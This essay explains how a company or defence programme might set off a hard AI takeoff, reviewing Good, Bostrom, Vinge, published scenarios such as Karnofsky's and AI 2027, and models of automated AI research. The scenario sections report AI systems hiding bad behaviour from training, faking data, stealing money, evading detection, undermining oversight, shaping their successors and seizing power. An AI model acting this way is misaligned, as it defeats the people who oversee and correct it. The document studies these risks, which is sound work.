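# How a company or a defence contractor could set off a hard takeoff in AI while chasing market dominance or weapons advantage

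## What is a hard takeoff, and why might it start inside one organisation?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI over days to months, too quickly for governments, rivals or the public to respond while it happens. In a soft takeoff, similar changes would take years. The idea dates from the early days of computing, and for most of its history it had little to do with any actual organisation. It has become relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems because they now use those systems to help build the next ones. A company racing for a market, or a military programme racing for better weapons, might therefore have both the means to start a takeoff and a reason to hurry.

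### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are among the best in the world. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers first collect and prepare data on a large scale. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from this data and becomes a "base model" with general background knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it, using curated feedback and specialised data to make it better at particular tasks.

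Pre-training is often the stage that needs the most compute, meaning the hardware and running time used to train AI, test ideas and run AI systems. The same report included a projection that compute for pre-training alone would cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027. Some developers own their hardware and others rent it from specialised providers.

A large training run can last three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), so developers have good reason to test ideas on a small scale first. A researcher proposes a change to the data, the algorithm or the training code, writes software to try it, runs the test, reads the result and judges whether the gain would hold at full size. This is hard to judge because small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Frontier companies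 employ thousands of researchers to do this work.

AI research automation means that AI systems carry out the coding, the experiments and the design work in that cycle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers already routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate artificial training data. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. The term covers everything from a coding assistant to a laboratory with no people in it, so it means little unless one also knows how much of the work humans still do. In late 2026 they still do a good deal of it. By Anthropic's own figure, AI completed 26% of the company's research work in August with only high-level human supervision.

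The share of a developer's research that relies on its own product determines how much each improvement speeds up the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster. Google's staff search the web for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so the company would save 0.05% of its work time and speed up its next improvement by about the same amount, which nobody would notice. If the improved product did nearly all of Google's research, a 10% gain would speed up the next round by nearly 10%, and the round after that would start from a higher base.

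### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

According to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen, first in 1959 and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version later writers cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed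 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument proves less than he thought, because a machine that can design a better machine might take a week or twenty years to do it, and progress could slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. He also assumed a machine that beats people at everything, but the loop of machines designing better machines requires only a system that is good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think developers may well automate this research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and would give the company that automates it a major competitive edge.

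Good's proviso about docility is now a field of study. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in a self-improving series, one misaligned generation could help build the next. Despite this risk, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, measures a takeoff from when a machine reaches rough parity with an ordinary adult to when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He separates the three by what people could do in the time. Over decades, they could train experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. Over months, they could not build new institutions but could use existing ones to address the problem. In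 a fast takeoff, they could do almost nothing except trigger a response planned beforehand, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he granted that a change of such size and speed has no precedent. He reasoned that a system's rate of improvement depends on how much effort goes into improving it and how hard it is to improve. Beyond a point he called the crossover, most of that effort comes from the system itself, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next.

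A hard takeoff, which takes days to months, spans the longer part of Bostrom's fast range and the shorter part of his moderate range. It helps to distinguish a hard takeoff from an intelligence explosion, although *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses the terms interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that outside institutions cannot respond to while it is under way. If a company made several years of progress in ten months while government inspectors on site had the power to halt its training runs, that would be an intelligence explosion but not a hard takeoff.

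Parts of Bostrom's case are now dated. He suggested that a machine that had just reached human level might read the whole internet and learn a great deal very fast. Commenters on the reading-group guide objected that such a machine would probably have read most of it before reaching that level, and developers do now train their models on internet text from the start. Bostrom also did not rule out a lone hacker, which is hard to square with training runs that cost a billion dollars. The guide found the argument for speed unconvincing. Its most disputable step seemed to be the assumption that progress before the crossover would already be explosive, or else that the crossover would be near. Much of the long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was also about this. One commenter argued that a promising project keeps attracting more effort, but that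 this is a long way from rivalling the rest of the world in producing what the project needs for its own improvement.

### Why the loop would sit inside one organisation

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the modern version of the loop, in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Better chips could also feed a loop, but they usually take years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately. The software loop is therefore faster, and the developer already has most of what it requires.

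One reason a hard takeoff might start inside one organisation is that whoever holds a model's weights can run as many copies of it as the available hardware allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, and after allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers at about today's running costs, which nobody yet has. It also assumes that all the capacity goes to research, although the same machines serve paying customers, and it does not settle whether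 so many AI researchers could find enough hardware to run their experiments. Even a much lower figure would far exceed the thousands of people whom frontier companies employ.

An AI company has its staff, code and records of past work in one place. It also has better data on its own research, and more expertise in it, than anyone else, so that research is a natural first thing for it to automate. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before public release or without one. Because the systems that matter for research are deployed internally first, Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate a substantial part of its research without outsiders seeing it.

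Outsiders could still detect a takeoff inside one organisation and intervene. If a developer rents its compute, the supplier could notice unusual activity and, in principle, interrupt it. Bostrom thought a small group of insiders might keep a moderate takeoff secret, as in a covert military programme, but he also expected intelligence agencies to watch the most promising private projects once they took the prospect of an explosion seriously. The host state could then nationalise a project or shut it down.

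An organisation might want to start a takeoff first to gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals economically and militarily. He reasoned that if a takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second had begun. Shulman (2011) suggested that a government might start an intelligence explosion because a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI could let it speed up the development of every new capability at once. He argued that better drones alone would not upset the balance between leading militaries, since a country that lagged slightly could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

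### Five claims

The threat of a hard takeoff from a company or a military programme depends on five claims, and each of them can fail separately.

1. AI automates AI research. AI systems come to do most or all of the cycle of ideas, code, experiments and judgement. The claim fails if some part of the cycle stays with people and holds up the rest.

2. Competitive incentives make the organisation close the loop, so that AI systems build their successors with few people in between. The claim fails if managers, investors, customers or commanders decide that they have more to lose than to gain.

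3. The loop speeds up and does not fade. Researchers summarise this in a number, the returns to research effort, written r. Above 1, the growing AI workforce outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas and progress accelerates; below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues read the limited evidence as leaning towards acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data indicate merely to sustain itself. Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved successor that replaces it. If every trip needed a new three-month training run, there could be only four in a year.

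4. Safety work falls behind. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, but people have to test the models and apply the rules. As humans do less of the research they may lose both the occasions and the expertise to notice that something is wrong. The claim fails if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, or if the organisation slows down until its safeguards are ready.

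5. Nobody outside stops it in time. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. The claim fails if regulators, suppliers or rival states see the acceleration early enough and have the means to interrupt it.

The five claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If someone gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, supposing the earlier ones were, the chance of all five would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the claims are not independent, since a company in a hurry is likely to automate sooner, spend less time on safety and tell outsiders less. Some danger can also remain when a claim is false. If the third claim is false, AI progress may still be fast enough over several years for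 safety work to fall behind. If only the fourth is false, the organisation keeps control of its AI systems, and everyone else is subject to whatever it decides to do with a decisive strategic advantage.

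## What do the published scenarios say would happen?

Several writers have told stories in which most or all of these five claims come true. Such a story is not evidence by itself, since a writer who needs the loop to speed up can write that it does. Added detail also makes a story less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the most detailed one, discussed this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. The stories show what a writer has to assume to get from a company with a successful product to a catastrophe. If a story includes dates and numbers, readers can also check them against events.

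### Early warnings about competition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge quoted Good's argument about the intelligence explosion and added a political one. If such a machine is possible, he wrote, someone will build it, even if every government understands and fears the threat. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

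Vinge used the same reasoning against safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, or build rules into them, and then use their results safely. Vinge replied that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

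Vinge's argument that a ban hands the advantage to someone else holds only if someone else can build the machine without getting caught. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so inspectors would have fewer places to look, but those organisations also have the most to gain from breaking a ban. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, because hardware might stop improving first, and he thought people could still influence how it began if it did.

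The American author James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) starts from an account of a human-level AI that improves itself into a superhuman one. Barrat worried about companies that develop AI in secret and about the military bodies that fund such research. Outsiders cannot object to a project they have never heard of, and a military funder already has a use in mind for the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing about the book in the *New Yorker*, questioned one of its main premises, that any sufficiently complex system with goals will tend to preserve itself and gather resources. However, he granted that machines' goals might change as they became smarter. In the preface to the 2023 edition, Barrat instead complained that technology executives were releasing AI to the public with no control over what followed.

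### Karnofsky: safety as far as sales require

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to explain how sensible managers would walk into a disaster one decision at a time, which neither Vinge nor Barrat had done. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, describes a world much like the present one, in which nobody makes special preparations for advanced AI.

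Companies begin by selling modest products, such as customer-service systems. Some of these give false information, insult customers or explain how to do something illegal. Because these faults hurt sales, the companies train the systems to avoid them, complaints fall, and some observers conclude that the market will ensure safety. Karnofsky doubts this because training rewards whatever looks good to the people judging it, so it may teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has developed this argument. Karnofsky compares the problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation.

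AI systems then take over much of the research. They write papers on AI almost unaided and do a lot of the chip design at companies such as Intel, although people still do some important parts of the work. They can do safety research too, but companies give it less money and attention than capabilities research, and it advances more slowly. New kinds of incident appear. One system fakes data to make its new algorithm look better than the old one, and another, told to find profitable trades, steals money through a security flaw. The companies train against each problem and again see fewer incidents.

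Karnofsky's scenario includes a debate between two colleagues at an AI company. One wants to build a model ten times larger than the state of the art within weeks. The other fears what will happen if they license it to all their existing customers, including military ones. The first replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market sooner, and that if their company stopped, a less cautious one would go ahead. The first also argues that if the company lobbied for regulation, other countries would catch up, and if it spent more on safety research, it would have less to spend on staying ahead. Each answer is plausible on its own, but together they rule out every precaution that might weaken the company's lead.

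The companies go on to sell systems that manage corporate finances, direct drone fleets and develop military strategy. Other AI systems build many of these systems. Researchers get better at reading a model's internal workings and find hints that some systems seek power whenever they can get away with it, but other people dispute the readings. By the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, the company has greatly improved the system behind it. AI systems end up with essentially all the power. Governments buy the systems, are lobbied by the companies and are finally run by AI, and none of them effectively slows AI development.

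Karnofsky does not expect the details to match the future, and he says his case for worrying about misaligned AI is far from conclusive. Even if training works as intended, an authoritarian government might build or steal a leading model and use its lead to defeat its enemies. He puts no dates on the story, which could describe a soft takeoff, though he says events might move much faster. The commercial pressure would be the same at either speed.

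### Aschenbrenner: the company effort becomes a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the state a much larger role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated trends in compute and algorithms and concluded that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He thought many copies of such an AI, working on their own company's research, might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, with very little human help.

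In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the company starts the process for commercial reasons, and national security then becomes the motive. He argued that superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that AI companies guarded their secrets too poorly to keep them from China, and that no start-up could be trusted to manage the result. He therefore expected the US government to launch a formal project by 2027 or 2028 and draw the leading developers into it. He expected the intelligence explosion to follow between 2027 and 2029, and superhuman AI to bring a decisive advantage in the 2030s. An advisory commission to Congress later recommended a similar government project.

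Aschenbrenner took misaligned AI seriously but thought researchers could probably solve the problem, partly with the help of AI. They would need time that a close race would not allow, so he wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead over China and use it to work on safety. His plan therefore depends on the government project staying well ahead, even though China would take the project as a sign that the race was worth entering.

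According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from mid-2026, the main forecasts were still unresolved. AI was good at coding, but nobody had demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish, and the government had no formal project, although its national-security involvement was growing. The post also put AI revenue well behind the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue run rate alone had passed $65 billion, according to an August 2026 Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

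### AI 2027: one company, one rival state, two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the most detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They present it as "one of many possible futures" and concede that much of it is guesswork. When they published it, they thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2027, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

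The main actor in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it is building the largest data centres in the world. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and China, whose leading company in the scenario is DeepCent.

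In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly contracts OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though the Pentagon's procurement process slows the work. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, can break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The company uses it only internally. Outside the company, only a few dozen US officials know its full abilities, but Chinese spies working inside OpenBrain know them too. China then steals the model.

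By the middle of 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, and research runs about ten times faster than people could manage alone. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, begins to undermine the company's oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5, to suit Agent-4's goals. The safety team finds signs of this but no proof. DeepCent is about two months behind, so OpenBrain might lose its lead if it paused.

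A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. AI systems direct the building of robots until there are enough to run an economy, then release a biological weapon that kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, which was written second to offer a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government pools the country's compute and its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to models that reason in text people can read, to catch misalignment as it appears. According to AI 2027's summary, the resulting superhuman AI answers to senior OpenBrain and government officials, who gain power over everyone else. Humanity survives in this ending because of how those officials choose to use the AI.

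Only the race ending is clearly a hard takeoff. In the slowdown ending, a government responds during the acceleration, though most of the public and nearly every other country can do nothing about it.

### How reality compares with AI 2027

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with their prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superhuman AI would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

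They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, gave a range of 70–90%. It also listed some misses. China had apparently not merged its AI companies into a single national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the story. The project also thought Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the story's OpenBrain, since neither was secure against current AI agents.

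This way of grading measures how fast the world is moving along the path in AI 2027, but it assumes that the world is on that path. More data will not fix this weakness. If progress stalls at a step that AI 2027 treats as easy, a figure of 75% for the earlier steps would not have shown the stall coming.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

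The 1.7 figure applies to AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from additional hardware, whereas the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 applies only to software research. The speed-up in software research alone would presumably have to be larger than 1.7. "Five months ahead" also refers only to this acceleration, not to the story as a whole. The estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and the same calculation at the bottom of that range gives an AI contribution of only about 1.2.

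Lifland and his co-authors nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will reach the point where it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. This surprise is a reason to take the new figure seriously, but also to be careful with the model's next forecast. They suggested explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their methods put the milestone anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.

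Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data from their report as proprietary. The article also notes that METR's estimate rests on scores from well-specified tests. Ramez Naam distrusts such measures. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that the length of real tasks the company's AI could finish grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 projected. Both findings could be correct if AI is improving much faster at clearly defined problems than at the untidy work around them. Whether an intelligence explosion follows would then depend on how much of AI research is untidy.

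In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He still thinks people should prepare for rapid progress that year.

### Where the stories agree and differ

In the scenarios by Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner, and in AI 2027, a developer uses its own AI for AI research before anyone can reliably check the AI's goals. In all three, a rival gives the developer a reason not to wait. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the scenarios were not developed independently. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and all three scenarios draw on a body of argument that goes back to I. J. Good.

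The scenarios differ on how quickly AI has to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both depend on that research accelerating sharply within a year or so. If the returns to research effort turn out to be below 1, both timetables fail. Most of Karnofsky's story could still happen, because the companies in it go wrong by trusting tests that their systems have learned to pass.

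Only AI 2027 depends on one American company being well ahead of the others. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* includes SE Gyges's objection that the story leaves out every competitor but one. A commenter replied that who builds superhuman AI first matters less than whether it is aligned, and that DeepCent also builds a potentially misaligned system in the story. Events give the objection some support, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. In January their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by one month. With a lead that short, any company that paused for safety could expect to lose first place almost at once, but it would also be harder for a single company to gain a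 decisive strategic advantage.

The scenarios differ most on the state's role. In Karnofsky's, governments never take charge. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to run the project, while AI 2027 has Washington pool the leading projects only in the slowdown ending. In all three, the takeoff starts outside defence contractors and military laboratories. The armed forces are involved either as customers of a company that already has the best models or as part of a government that takes over the work.

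## How could automated AI research run away, and what could hold it back?

The published scenarios rely on a feedback loop, but many technologies help to improve themselves without running away. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which then run better design software, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. AI research could go differently because AI systems can do research themselves.

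### The loop and its equation

In the first step of the loop, better AI enlarges the research workforce. If engineers halve the computation needed to run a model, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same machines. If the model also becomes more capable, each copy can take on tasks that used to need a person. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

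In the second step, the enlarged workforce builds better AI by finding better algorithms, improving the training data and writing faster code. The speed-ups companies have measured so far come from AI working under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

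For a laboratory in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, researchers usually start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the quality of the AI, measured for instance by how much research it can do in a day on that hardware. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant and p is a power. AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast if p is 1, and four times as fast if p is 2.

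Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, k × A^(p−1). When p is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises. The AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Suppose p is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 4 months. Once A has doubled, its growth rate is 2^0.5, or 1.41, times what it was, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 as long, or 2.8 months. The following ones take 2 months, 1.4 months and 1 month. An endless series that shrinks like this has a finite sum, 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71), which is about 14 months with the first doubling included. Small differences in p produce very different futures from the same start:

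| Power p | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 16 months | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |

In the bottom row, A passes every finite level before the 14 months are up. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a vertical line that it never reaches. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. People in the field typically think the curve could fit well for a while and then break down as AI nears some limit, which might still be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

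### A trip around the loop takes time

Ord's main correction is to the equation's assumption that AI improves continuously. Real AI improves in steps, because a developer has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute anything. If each generation takes a fixed time, only a finite number of successors can appear before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the steps are.

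Growth can still be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, with time measured in generations, A reaches infinity after exactly one generation in the continuous equation. In the stepwise version, where each successor adds A² to A, the first generation only doubles A to 2, and the next three raise it to 6, 42 and 1,806. If a generation takes three months, all of this growth happens in one year.

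An asymptote returns only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose successive trips around the loop took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first. The total time would still grow without limit, so only finitely many trips would fit before any given date. If each trip instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a toy model like this in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole infinite series takes four.

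Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero in practice. A new method of printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better way of pre-training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software scaffold around itself in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too. He finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would accelerate while automation cut the generation time from human speed towards machine speed, then continue as a steady but much faster exponential before levelling off.

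None of this makes a fast takeoff safe, as Ord stresses. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. The time each generation takes limits how much can happen in days or weeks. A developer that can improve an existing model every week gets through a dozen generations during one three-month training run.

### Two numbers that share a threshold

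The power p has to come from somewhere, and most researchers take it from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In his model, new ideas depend on the number of researchers, L, and on the stock of existing ideas, A:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and below 1 they lose some of that gain by duplicating each other's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers grows slowly, which limits how fast A can grow. With AI researchers on fixed hardware, L is proportional to the AI's efficiency, A. Substituting A for L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + λ − β).

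Chan and colleagues start from the same model but report a different number, the returns to research effort r, which is λ divided by β. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. But they describe its speed differently, and they are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for the power p. Someone who puts an r of 1.5 from one paper into the other's equation will usually get the wrong doubling times.

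Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how long progress would take to become ten times faster. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The pace roughly triples in the first year, then rises to more than ten times today's in the next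 five months.

The projection assumes that AI already does all the research at the start, that r stays constant, and that neither compute nor data runs short. It also assumes that the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to A, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable when the gains are in capability. The tenfold speed-up requires software to become more than 350 times better on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1, and nobody knows whether a 350-fold improvement is within those limits.

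The λ value of 1.40 is also questionable. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, whereas in Jones's model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and p would fall from 1.39 to 1.28. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 23 months instead of 17. The timing therefore depends on λ as well as r, though 23 months would still be very fast.

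### Diminishing returns

Researchers in chips, farming and drug development have all had to work harder for each further gain after making the easy discoveries. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR point out that better technology does not speed up progress enough to make it self-sustaining in any traditional industry economists have studied. They also think that AI working alone on algorithms may soon use up the improvements within its reach. People who have used AI this way have often noticed this effect.

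An r above 1 already allows for diminishing returns, but the estimates of r come from a period when compute was growing very quickly. They will be too high if they credit researchers with progress that came from larger machines. Some algorithms work far better at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Gains from such algorithms would come more slowly on fixed hardware.

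Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training and treat a gain in capability as if it only added more researchers of the same kind, but one brilliant researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people who had published in a subfield as a proxy for research effort, which could bias r in either direction. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these models only where growth was a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

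### Compute for experiments

New ideas need testing, and tests use hardware. If a laboratory's machines are already full, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far thinking can replace experiments, using what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more researchers, who can design better or smaller experiments. A software-driven explosion is then possible if the returns to research are high enough. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits progress. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

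The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. σ is above 1 if companies raised their compute per researcher by a larger factor than the relative price of compute fell. On this test σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They counted how many experiments close to the size of the best models a company could run, instead of how much compute it had, because these experiments need more compute as the models grow. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

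The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training each year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, the error would matter little. If it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how they calculated compute prices. Another method gave 0.89, just below the threshold.

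The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what happens at full size. Researchers can already use very small models to forecast some results for larger ones. More efficient algorithms do not help with this, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model by the same factor. AI systems would help if they were consistently better than people at extrapolating from small tests, but nobody has shown whether they can be.

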